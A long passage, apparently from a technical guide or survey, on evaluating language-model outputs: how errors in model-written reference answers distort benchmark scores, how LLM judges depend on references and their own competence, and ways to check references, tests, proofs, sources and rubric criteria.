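The form of the golden answer also has to suit the grading method. *EmbGen* (2026) notes that scores based on word overlap can penalise a longer, more complete answer when the reference is short. A short reference therefore works better with a model as judge than with a word-overlap score.

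### Required facts as questions and answers

*DoGMaTiQ* automatically creates the list of facts required in a long report based on news articles. It stores each fact as a question with its accepted answers, and links every answer to the document it came from. A model summarises each relevant document and writes one to six question-and-answer pairs from the summary. The software then merges questions that mean the same thing. For example, "What is the Statue of Liberty's height?" and "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" become one question that accepts both 305 feet and 93 metres.

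Next, a model removes implausible answers and decides whether a report needs to give all the remaining answers to a question or just one. For example, a report might need to list both the receipt and the approval form to answer "Which documents must I attach?", but it can give the statue's height in either unit. Finally, a classifier trained on human-written facts ranks the questions by 19 criteria, including clarity and relevance to the request, and keeps the top 20. A report's score is the share of these questions that it answers correctly.

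*DoGMaTiQ* tested the method by ranking 59 systems twice with the same automatic marker, once using its own facts and once using human-written ones. It compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The result was 0.734, compared with 0.591 when the 20 questions were picked at random from the same pool, so choosing the right facts matters a good deal.

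Tau fell to 0.505 against a ranking in which people had written the facts and marked the reports. It rose only to 0.578 when people wrote the facts and the automatic marker marked the reports, so most of the disagreement with the human ranking remained.

The results also depended on which model wrote the facts. The main version used Anthropic's Claude. When Llama wrote them instead, tau against the ranking from human-written facts fell from 0.734 to 0.319. Ten of the 59 systems had used Llama to write their own lists of facts while preparing their reports, and the Llama-written test greatly inflated their scores. The paper mainly attributes the drop to this circularity, though it also reports that Llama's facts were less tailored to the requests. Against the fully human ranking, the Llama and Claude versions tied at 0.505, but the Llama version ordered the best systems less accurately.

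### A reference adapted to each response

RevisEval, a method from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, makes a new reference for every response. A model takes the request and the candidate's response and writes an improved version of the response, which a judge or a word-overlap score then uses as the reference. When the task is to choose between two responses, the model picks one at random to revise and uses the other as guidance.

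This helps overlap scores because the reference keeps the candidate's wording wherever the model sees nothing to fix. Take two replies to the expense question and count how many of the reference's words each one contains:

| Reply | Overlap with "45 days from the end of the trip" | Adapted reference | Overlap with adapted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You should submit it within 45 days of getting back" (right) | 3 of 8 words | The same reply, unchanged | 10 of 10 words |
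| "60 days from the end of the trip" (wrong) | 7 of 8 words | "45 days from the end of the trip" | 7 of 8 words |

With adapted references the right reply wins, though the wrong one still gets a high score because its mistake is only one word long.

The improvement in practice was modest. For story endings, the correlation between ROUGE scores and human ratings rose from 0.02 with human-written references to 0.17 with adapted ones. GPT-4 was also tested as a judge on AlpacaFarm, a set of open requests where the aim is to pick the response that people preferred. It agreed with people's choices 70.9% of the time without a reference, 67.7% with its own direct answer as the reference and 72.9% with an adapted one. On LLMBar, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, the direct answer did slightly better than the adapted reference, at 79.9% against 79.0%. Zhang and colleagues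 suggest this is because such instructions tend to have a single right response, so a fixed reference is enough.

A reference made by revising the candidate's answer can still expose mistakes in that answer. When a response converted 15°C to 77°F, the revised version gave the correct 59°F, and a judge comparing the two could see the mistake. But this only works if the revising model notices the mistake, and it is prompted to return the original if that is "good enough". If the assistant's answer is 60 days and the revising model has never seen the announcement, the reference will probably give 60 days as well.

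Zhang and colleagues argue that a mistake left in the revised reference does little harm. In their example, the revised text keeps an error from one response but adds a good passage from the other, so it resembles both equally and gives neither an advantage. This argument applies only when the evaluator compares two responses. If it scores a single response and the model returns that response unchanged as the reference, the response gets a perfect match despite its mistake.

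The results on the hard science questions fit this concern. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69.4% without a reference and 70.9% with an adapted one, so revision added little where the model often didn't know the answer. An evaluator who uses RevisEval for factual questions should therefore give the revising model the source passage too.

### Do model-written references rank systems correctly?

Even if some references are wrong, a test may still put systems in the right order. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) checked this on four datasets in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*. SQuAD and ASQA contain general questions based on Wikipedia. Launchpad and Sales contain real questions that users asked internal assistants at the software company Pega. Each dataset supplied 94 to 100 human questions with reference answers.

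For each dataset, GPT-4o then wrote 100 new questions and answers from a sample of the documents. van Elburg and colleagues deliberately used a basic prompt and no filtering. They ranked the same retrieval-augmented assistants on the human and model-written tests, using several scores, and used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings.

In the first experiment, every assistant used GPT-4o-mini to write its answers and only the retrieval settings varied. One retrieved a single passage, one retrieved up to five, one up to ten, and one always retrieved ten, however poorly they matched the question. The two tests mostly agreed, with an average tau across the datasets of 0.84 when answers were scored with BLEU and 0.67 with ROUGE.

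The exception was a score for whether the search results ranked the most relevant passages highest, which had an average tau of 0.08. On the model-written questions, this score was high under every setting, since the top passage was usually enough to answer them. On most of the human tests, the assistant did clearly worse with only one passage.

The second experiment fixed the retrieval settings and varied the answering model. The candidates were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which was missing from the Sales test. This time the rankings often differed. Tau was low for several combinations of dataset and score, and sometimes negative, meaning the model-written test reversed more pairs of models than it ordered correctly.

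van Elburg and colleagues offer two explanations. The model-written questions were simpler and more specific, so they allowed fewer kinds of good answer. This probably matters more when the answering models differ, because each has its own way of writing, whereas all the assistants in the first experiment wrote alike. The references may also have favoured GPT-4o's style, and GPT-4o was itself a candidate. Style in the references can't be the whole explanation, though, because the rankings also disagreed on scores that don't use a reference at all. For those, the difference must come from the questions.

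The human tests were also an imperfect standard. Experts created the Launchpad and Sales references by editing answers from Pega's assistants, so those references may also carry a model's style.

All these figures are rough because they come from so few systems, which is also why van Elburg and colleagues didn't test for statistical significance. Four systems make only six pairs, and swapping one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. The contrast between the experiments is still plausible, and it suggests that model-written tests are safer for tuning an assistant's retrieval than for choosing its answering model. GPT-5 wrote BRIGHT-PRO's references and marked the answers, and one of the two answering models was the related GPT-5-mini. But this is mostly the safer kind of use, because the benchmark compares search tools while holding the answering model fixed.

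Retrieval comparisons can also go wrong when a model writes the questions. In Kucia and Gawlik's tests, adding keyword matching to a search by meaning put the right page in the top five results for 89.6% of the generated questions, up from 84.9%. On the students' questions, the share fell from 54.5% to 52.7%, and each search took 1.7 times as long. A team that relied on the generated questions would have chosen the slower system with no benefit to its users.

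## Checking golden answers, and what their errors do to the score

Repeated sampling and good records make a model-written reference more likely to be right, but someone still has to check the references to find out how many are wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the maths and reasoning part of MT-Bench and found 15 of them (37.5%) wrong or inconsistent. They call a reference inconsistent if its final answer is right but its reasoning is invalid. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of 0 and concluded that the points lie on a straight line.

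GPT-4 answered those questions unaided. Giving the model a source helps but doesn't guarantee a correct reference. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can compute medical risk scores from patient notes. Its makers had GPT-3.5 match notes to scores and GPT-4 extract the relevant facts, then ran code that applied each score's formula. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers are wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. The estimate comes mostly from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, though physicians checked 50 of the most doubtful cases.

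### How much the judge depends on the reference

To test how a reference affects a judge, Krumdick and colleagues had six models, from Gemma 2 2B up to GPT-4o, answer their 160 finance questions and the 40 MT-Bench questions for which they had written corrected references. Financial professionals marked the 1,200 responses, and the researchers helped mark those to MT-Bench. Five of the six models then served as judges. In one task the judge marked a single response, and in the other it picked the correct response from a pair with one right and one wrong answer. The judge had either no reference, its own answer as the reference, or a human-written reference.

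Since the judges had also been candidates, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. These are the kappas between GPT-4o and the experts:

| Task | GPT-4o's own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a pair | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Choosing from a pair | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
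| Marking one response | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Marking one response | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o judged poorly on questions it couldn't answer itself, unless it had a human reference. Using its own answer as the reference probably made its judging worse in the paired task, though the margins of error around the two scores, 0.30 and 0.16, overlap slightly. *Do Before You Judge* reports the same effect. As in maths, a small judge with references did better than a larger one without. Across all the single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63, against 0.47 for GPT-4o with none.

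Human references might help because people wrote them or because they are correct. To find out, Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and gave all five judges different references for them:

| Reference | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed by experts | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
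| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by a person to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error for 0.69 and 0.61 overlap, so most of the benefit seems to come from the reference being correct. A subtly wrong reference did more harm than an irrelevant one, because it led judges to mark correct answers wrong.

The judges also had a higher false-positive rate on their own answers than on other models' answers, whatever reference they had. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference, and smaller with a human-written reference.

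These models are old, and a current one could answer many more of the questions. That should leave fewer questions on which a judge is unreliable, but a newer judge may be no better on those it still can't answer. Most of the questions are about finance, and the figures leave out answers without a clear expert verdict. The experts also saw the human reference while marking and were told to grade as if it were correct. Some of their agreement with judges given human references therefore comes from using the same reference, and mistakes in those references would go unnoticed. In one published example, the reference uses a property value of $550,744,248.99 instead of the $550,750,000 given in the question, although the final percentage is the same.

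### False solutions in physics marking

Newer judges also make mistakes when the reference is wrong. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from UK school exams and university textbooks. The markers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. Each marked every answer without a solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by mechanically changing the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or shifting it by a factor of ten.

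Yeadon and colleagues averaged the five models' marks and compared the result with the majority mark of three people:

| Solution in the prompt | Average error, as a share of available marks | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.85 |
| Correct | 0.083 | 0.89 |
| False | 0.316 | 0.77 |

All five models graded much worse when given a false solution than when given none. For five questions, every model gave zero to an answer that the human markers considered fully correct.

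The models didn't follow the false solutions completely. The human markers awarded 61.6% of the available marks on average, so giving every answer zero would have produced an error of about 0.62, twice the actual figure. The rank correlation, where 1 means that models and people put the answers in the same order and 0 means no relation, also stayed fairly high. But all the answers came from GPT-3.5, so this doesn't show whether false references would change the ranking of different candidates.

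### How reference errors change the score

The effect on a candidate's score depends on what the candidate says when the reference is wrong. Assume for simplicity that the judge always follows the reference, which Lee and colleagues found to be nearly true of GPT-5 but not of GPT-4o. Let *e* be the share of references that are wrong and *a* the candidate's accuracy on questions with right references. Let *s* be the share of the other questions on which the candidate gives the same wrong answer as the reference. The candidate earns marks for correct answers where the reference is right and for repeated errors where it is wrong:

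measured score = (1 − *e*) · *a* + *e* · *s*

If *b* is the candidate's true accuracy on the questions with wrong references, its true score is (1 − *e*) · *a* + *e* · *b*. Subtracting one from the other gives the distortion:

measured score − true score = *e* · (*s* − *b*)

When a fraction *e* of the reference answers are wrong, the score is too high if the candidate repeats those wrong answers more often than it answers the same questions correctly, and too low if it repeats them less often. The score can be off by at most *e* in either direction, but the gap between two candidates' scores can be off by up to 2*e*.

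Suppose 20 of the company's 200 references are wrong, so *e* is 10%. Two assistants each correctly answer 144 of the 180 questions with correct references (80%) and 6 of the 20 with wrong ones (30%), so both have a true score of 150 out of 200, or 75%. One assistant comes from a different family from the reference writer and gives the same wrong answer as the reference on 1 of the 20 questions. The other comes from the same family and does so on 12.

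| Candidate | Marks where the reference is right | Marks where it is wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated assistant | 144 of 180 | 1 of 20 | 72.5% | 75% |
| Related assistant | 144 of 180 | 12 of 20 | 78% | 75% |
| Perfect assistant | 180 of 180 | 0 of 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Copy of the reference writer | 180 of 180 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 90% |

The related assistant scores 5.5 points higher than another assistant that is equally accurate, and an assistant that always repeats the reference writer's answer scores higher than one that is always right.

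The 5% and 60% are invented, but real models can differ a lot in how often they agree with wrong references. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, studied this in tests where a model picks the best of several given answers. On questions whose reference was probably wrong, one reward model (a model trained to score answers) agreed with the reference 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have been trained on the benchmark's labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such tests. If 5% of the references were wrong, a difference of 40 percentage points in *s* would change the final score by 2 points.

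A lead that small often decides a ranking. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies systems that identify which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. The leading systems are within a point of each other, so errors in a few per cent of the labels can determine their order.

The physics experiment shows only how errors in golden answers lower scores. Few candidates would multiply the right answer by ten, so *s* was close to zero. A model's real mistakes tend to be more plausible, and other models are more likely to make them too.

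The original reference answers in MedCalc-Bench relied on GPT-4, which is older and weaker than the models being tested. Ye and colleagues found that leading models scored 16 to 23 points lower against these answers than against recomputed ones. This is probably because the leading models avoid many of GPT-4's mistakes, so some of their correct answers are marked wrong. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the recomputed answers, so they may favor models that resemble it.

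### Verify references instead of writing them

Krumdick and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least verify their references, and conclude from the kappas of 0.69 and 0.61 that verifying a model's answers is good enough. Verification saves more work when more of the model's answers are correct. GPT-4o answered 68% of the paper's finance questions correctly, so an expert verifying its answers would still have had to rewrite about a third of them.

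The company should save more time, because its reference writer works from a source. The checker reads the question, opens the announcement, confirms that it still states the current rule, and compares the reference with the quoted passage. If that takes five minutes per reference, checking all 200 takes about two working days, compared with five weeks to write them from scratch. The checker should also note ambiguous questions and any other acceptable answers.

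People can be too ready to accept what a model has written. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants corrected emissions tables that an AI system had filled in. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI made fewer corrections and missed more errors. More sceptical participants were more accurate overall, though they also changed more entries that were already right.

Ye and colleagues reduced this risk by having physicians work out most of their cases without seeing the original or recomputed answers. On the 50 cases the physicians reviewed, the original answers matched theirs 20% of the time and the recomputed answers 74%. Neither figure describes the whole benchmark, because Ye and colleagues picked cases where the original and recomputed answers differed most.

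Working blind takes longer, but the company could do it for a few dozen questions to see whether the ordinary check missed any errors. It could also slip some deliberately wrong references in among the others and count how many the checker catches.

### Check a random sample first

Spending two days checking 200 short references is practical. A company with 2,000 references, or with questions that need a specialist, should start by checking 100 picked at random. If 8 turn out to be wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 8%, but another sample of 100 might have contained 5 or 12 wrong references.

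The usual textbook formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share found wrong and *n* is the sample size. Here it gives 8% plus or minus 5 points. The formula works badly when errors are rare, and if the checker finds none it gives a margin of zero. Wilson's interval, which most statistics software can calculate, handles these cases better:

| References checked | Found wrong | 95% range for the error rate |
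|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 4% to 15% |
| 400 | 32 | 6% to 11% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% to 4% |

Checking four times as many references roughly halves the width of the range. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how the company will use the scores. Under the formula for the distortion, an error rate of 15% could make a single score wrong by up to 15 points. That might not matter if one assistant leads by 40 points, but it would matter a great deal if the lead were 3.

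The 8 errors may also have a common cause. If 5 of them came from the old handbook, the company should correct every other reference based on it. It should then draw a new random sample, because the first no longer represents the corrected set.

### Then check where strong candidates agree against the reference

The candidates' answers can help find more errors in the references. If several strong candidates give the same answer and it conflicts with the reference, someone should check that reference again.

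Land and Bikel tested a version of this on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, with answers from 114 models. They used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same results. On a sound question, stronger models match the reference more often than weaker ones, so Land and Bikel flagged questions where stronger models matched it less often. One flagged question, about business etiquette in Japan, had a reference answer stating that women are expected to lead meetings.

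Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong reference. Ranking the questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference did nearly as well, at 91.5%. Of all the questions the full method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or too subjective to have one right answer, compared with 3% of those it didn't flag. The method needs a reasonable number of models, but it still found many errors with only seven. In that test, 71% of the 100 most suspicious questions had wrong references, compared with 75% when ranking by disagreement alone.

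Land and Bikel couldn't have people review 20,000 questions, so these percentages rely on GPT-5.4's assessment of several strong models' responses. Neither the method nor the assessment would detect an error that all the strong models shared. Strong models can also agree on a plausible wrong answer while weaker ones guess, which produces the same pattern as a wrong reference. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag only as a reason for review. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, models similarly help choose which labels to review, and people decide what each label should be.

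Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, compared questions that are easy for models with ones that are hard. They had twelve models answer 3,076 medical questions, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 612 of the published answers without seeing any model's response. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answer, re-examined every answer Claude flagged.

| Questions | Answers audited | Flags that survived the second review |
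|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All twelve models got it wrong | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| All twelve models got it right | 60 | 0 |

When at least eight models had given the same supposedly wrong answer, the flag was upheld in 59 of 94 cases. Of the 125 flags upheld overall, only 22 were for published answers that were simply wrong, and 3 were for outdated answers. In 37 cases another answer was equally defensible, and in 63 the question was ambiguous or flawed. In a free-text test, many of these would need a clearer question or a longer list of accepted answers.

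Removing the flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. This is less alarming than the example of the two assistants. The questions come from existing exams and datasets, so the errors probably don't favour any one model family, and *s* may be similar for all twelve models. There is no such reason to expect a similar *s* across models when the references were written by a model related to one of the candidates.

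The error rate among disputed questions is a poor estimate of the rate in the whole set. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) studied ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that two groups had rechecked by hand. Of the images that every classifier in a set of 66 got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Of the images that a single classifier got wrong, 28% had a wrong label. A benchmark that keeps only the questions models fail will therefore collect bad references along with hard questions.

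To estimate the overall error rate from both kinds of check, an evaluator has to weight each check's error rate by the number of questions it represents. Suppose strong candidates jointly reject 200 of the 2,000 references, and 60% of those turn out to be wrong. A random sample of the other 1,800 finds 3% wrong. The estimated total is 120 + 54 = 174 wrong references, or 8.7%. Nearly a third of these are among the references the candidates didn't jointly reject.

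### Why checking only disputed answers is not enough

Searching for disagreements between the reference and the candidate answers misses the errors they share. Those shared errors inflate scores, so correcting only the disputed references can make the scores less accurate.

On the 20 questions with wrong references, the related assistant from the earlier example repeats the reference's error 12 times, gives the right answer 6 times and gives a different wrong answer twice. If the company tests only this assistant and checks every reference that its answers contradict, it will find 8 of the 20 errors. Correcting them gives the assistant 6 more marks, raising its score from 78% to 81%. Its true score is still 75%, so the check has doubled the distortion from 3 points to 6.

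The unrelated assistant would contradict 19 of the 20 wrong references, so including it would help a lot if the company checks a reference whenever either assistant contradicts it. If the company waits until both do, it will miss most of the shared errors.

In the physics study, the models sometimes agreed on a wrong mark. When the five models marked without a solution, the 20% of answers on which their marks differed most contained 59% of the total marking error, so having a person check those answers would be a good use of time. But all five gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers gave zero, usually because the number was wrong but looked plausible and had the right units. Checking only the answers the models disagreed on would have missed these. With the correct solution in the prompt, the number of such cases fell to 2.

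The models' disagreement also predicts their marking error less well when a question has many good answers. The correlation was 0.85 on the school and textbook questions, but 0.40 on longer university exam questions and −0.28 on essays.

The zero in Nananukul and Kejriwal's table needs the same caution. Even if the auditor was right every time, finding no errors in 60 answers is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. The auditor was also a model and may share some mistakes with the twelve models it checked. The company should have a person check a random sample of the questions on which every candidate agrees with the reference. That person should compare the reference answers with the original documents and search again for any documents that have replaced them.

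## Grading when there is no reference answer

Most of the live assistant's replies will have no reference answer, so a judge has to rely on what it learned in training. It can notice that a reply contradicts itself or doesn't address the question, but if the judge is wrong about the filing deadline, nothing in its prompt will correct it.

### The judge as a hidden solver

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models such a judge as a "latent solver", which works out its own answer, even if it never writes it down, and passes a reply that matches. The judge's competence, *c*, is the probability that its own answer is right. A right reply passes with probability *c*, so the judge's false-negative rate is 1 − *c*. A wrong reply passes only if the judge has made the same mistake, which happens with probability *ρ*, the judge's false-positive rate.

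Chen and colleagues use the *AUC* (area under the curve) to measure how well a judge tells right replies from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen right reply a higher mark than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and one that marks at random has 0.5.

A judge that only passes or fails replies puts the pair in the right order when it passes the right reply and fails the wrong one, which has probability *c*(1 − *ρ*). It ties when it passes both or fails both, with probability *cρ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *ρ*). Adding half the ties gives:

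AUC = *c*(1 − *ρ*) + ½[*cρ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *ρ*)] = ½(1 + *c* − *ρ*)

Shared errors therefore cost a judge exactly as much as competence gains it.

If the judge's errors are independent of the candidate's and spread evenly over *k* possible answers, *ρ* is easy to work out. The judge is wrong with probability 1 − *c*, and it picks the candidate's particular wrong answer one time in *k* − 1, so *ρ* = (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). Take a judge that gets 70% of four-option questions right:

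- With independent errors, *ρ* = 0.3/3 = 0.1, and the AUC is ½(1 + 0.7 − 0.1) = 0.80.
- If *ρ* is 0.4, the AUC is ½(1 + 0.7 − 0.4) = 0.65.

A value of 0.4 is possible only if the judge is less accurate on the questions the candidate gets wrong. If it were right on 70% of those questions, it could share at most 30% of the candidate's errors. So the example assumes that the judge is right on 70% of the questions the candidate gets right and at most 60% of the rest. Related models may well fit this pattern, since they tend to find the same questions hard.

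With independent errors, the AUC is above 0.5 only if *c* is above 1/*k*, the score from guessing. The AUC falls if the judge and the assistant share more errors than independence would produce, and once *ρ* reaches *c* the judge is no better than chance, however many questions it can answer. Free text allows many possible wrong answers, but some are much more likely than others, so two models can still give the same one. The judge in the example would have an AUC of 0.85 if it never gave the same wrong answer as the assistant, but if both lack the finance announcement, they could easily both answer 30 days.

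### How well the model fits

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on answers by Anthropic's Claude Haiku, with Haiku and the larger Claude Sonnet as judges. They measured each judge's competence by having it answer the questions itself. They then used the formula for independent errors to calculate the highest AUC each judge should reach, because shared errors and random noise can only lower the AUC.

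| Questions | Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Predicted limit | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research maths, five options | Sonnet | 27% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 57% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 63% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate science, four options | Sonnet | 63% | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science, four options | Haiku | 54% | 0.694 | 0.794 |

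Four of the five results stay under the limit, but a limit is easier to satisfy than an exact prediction. The maths result is more informative, because Sonnet barely beat guessing when answering the maths questions and could not tell right answers from wrong ones when judging them. Four open-weight judges showed the same pattern, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57 on maths and 0.67 to 0.80 on the factual questions.

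On the factual questions, Haiku answered more accurately than Sonnet but was a much worse judge. The candidate was also Haiku, so shared errors are a natural explanation. If they caused the whole shortfall, the formula gives a *ρ* of about 0.37 for Haiku and 0.10 for Sonnet. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure *ρ* directly, and noise could account for some of the difference.

An evaluator using the formula should measure *c* on questions like those in the test, because a published benchmark score is likely to be too high. On the graduate science questions, Sonnet scored 84% when Chen and colleagues left out the questions where it ran out of space before answering, and 63% when they counted those as wrong. It scored 55% on a newer set of similar questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training.

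### How a mix of easy and hard questions flatters a judge

A judge can have a high AUC without reading the answers. Suppose a candidate answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and gets 90 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones right. A judge that passes every answer to an easy-looking question and fails the others will pass 90% of the right answers and only 10% of the wrong ones. Its AUC is 0.90, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong answers to the same question.

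The remedy is to collect several answers to each question and compare right and wrong answers only within the same question. On the factual questions, this lowered Sonnet's AUC from 0.855 to 0.735. Chen and colleagues couldn't make this correction on the graduate science set because it had only one answer per question. The missing correction may explain why Haiku exceeded its limit there. They also suggest that seeing the candidate's reasoning may have helped Haiku solve questions it couldn't solve alone.

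The model covers only questions with a single right answer, graded without a list of criteria or outside evidence. Even for these questions, checking an answer is sometimes easier than solving the problem. A judge that couldn't solve the problem may still notice that an answer has the wrong units or that a step in the working doesn't follow. In such cases the formula underestimates the judge's grading accuracy.

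### Answering first, then judging

If a judge works out its own answer, it should mark best on the questions it can answer. *Do Before You Judge* tested this with eleven judges and found only a weak correlation between answering a question correctly and marking it correctly, after controlling for whether the candidate's answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and below 0.5 in all of them.

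This suggests that the latent-solver model is too simple. Under that model, a judge should pass a right answer only if it has found that answer itself. But the judges were too lenient, each marking on average between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers correct than were correct. When a judge accepts answers this readily, its own competence matters less.

The paper then gave each judge its own answer as the reference, as Zheng and colleagues had done. The correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. A judge given its own answer does roughly what Chen and colleagues assume, which is to compare two answers. An evaluator can then use the judge's accuracy at answering questions to predict how well it will grade other answers to them.

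Writing its own reference makes a judge's marks more predictable but gives it no new knowledge, because the reference comes from the same training it would have used to mark the reply. Krumdick and colleagues' expert marks suggested that a wrong reference can even make it a worse judge. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the method improved marking only for judges that answered more than about half the questions correctly. According to the paper, this threshold probably varies between datasets.

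To do better than the judge's own knowledge, the evaluator needs information from somewhere else. It doesn't have to be a written answer.

### Running code and checking proofs

Suppose the company asks a model for a function that calculates the filing deadline. Under the finance announcement, the deadline is 30 April for a trip that ended on 31 March and 16 May for one that ended on 1 April. A function that gets either date wrong is incorrect, whatever any judge thinks of the code. It may still fail on a leap year or a blank entry even if it gets both dates right.

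*Decided or Open?* (2026) applies this to leaderboards for software repair, where models write patches (small changes to existing code). A leaderboard that counts every patch as correct until a test proves it wrong reports the highest score the evidence allows, which more valid tests can lower but not raise.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote a formal specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, for each of the 500 real software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They found that about a quarter of the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test still broke the specification on some input.

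A machine-checked proof covers every input that the specification allows. In one problem, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires a frame that contains every point and touches the outermost point on each side, and a proof shows that the code always produces such a frame. But no proof can show that the specification matches what people wanted. When Opus had to write its own specifications, only 56% passed an audit by other language-model agents. The rest usually failed because they specified only part of the required behaviour. Opus solved no more problems with its own specifications than with none, whereas being given correct ones raised its success rate from 85% to 95%. If the same model writes the specification and the code, it can misread the task in both, and the proof can still succeed.

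Test suites need checking just as reference answers do, because tests can also fail good code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the intended replacement, are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others are too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

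Passing tests is better evidence of correctness on some tasks than on others. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), reviewers looked at 216 patches that passed the tests but differed from the known fix, and rejected only 4. The paper suggests this is because a debugging patch starts from a nearly correct program, so there is less to get wrong. Even correct code can be hard to maintain. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) points out that a patch can pass every test and still contain duplicated logic or fragile assumptions.

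### Comparing claims with source documents

Most of the assistant's replies aren't code, but all of them should be based on company documents. A judge can split a reply into separate claims and look for a passage in those documents that supports each one. This lets it check whether a stated deadline is supported, for example, without being given the correct date.

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) show how much access to the source text can matter. On ten translation, summarising and reviewing tasks, they had GPT-4o-mini produce some honest texts and some that were careless or deliberately distorted. The same model then judged them. With the source as context, it scored the honest texts higher by at least half a standard deviation on nine of the ten tasks. Without the source, it did so on only four, and on three it scored the bad texts higher. In one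 example, a news summary with an invented conspiracy theory scored higher than a summary written by a person.

Documents also give the judge information from outside the model family, though a judge from the same family as the assistant may still misread a difficult passage in the same way.

Documents go out of date, as the old handbook did, so the judge has to do a new search instead of relying on the page the assistant cited. A source check also does little to detect omissions. A reply that gives the right deadline but doesn't mention that claims need receipts contains no unsupported statement. When the judge finds no support for a statement, the statement may be false, or the right document may be missing.

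### Yes-or-no criteria

For open requests, the evaluator can write a short list of criteria, often called a *rubric*, instead of an answer. For the question about last year's office move, the list might be:

- Does the reply name at least two problems?
- Does the incident log record each problem it names?
- Does it say how the company dealt with each one?

A reply about the lifts and a reply about the lost crates can both meet all three.

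Narrow questions like these make a judge less likely to reward a review just for making a good impression. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o grade reviews on four broad criteria: understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. On students' reviews of each other's project proposals, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with an instructor's grades, the highest of the ten measures tested. But when they replaced human reviews of research papers with reviews Claude had written from the abstracts alone, GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review also raised the scores slightly. A criterion such as "Does the review discuss a result that isn't in the abstract?" would probably have identified most of the reviews Claude wrote.

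A full score shows only that the reply meets the criteria on the list. If no criterion checks whether the advice is still current, an outdated reply can score 100%. Criteria about facts also need a source, or the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. Even when marking yes-or-no criteria, a judge can favour replies from models in its own family.

### Looking for contradictions

If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so an evaluator can find some errors without knowing the correct answers. For example, an assistant might say that employees have 45 days after a trip to file a claim, but say no when asked separately, "My trip ended 40 days ago, can I still claim?"

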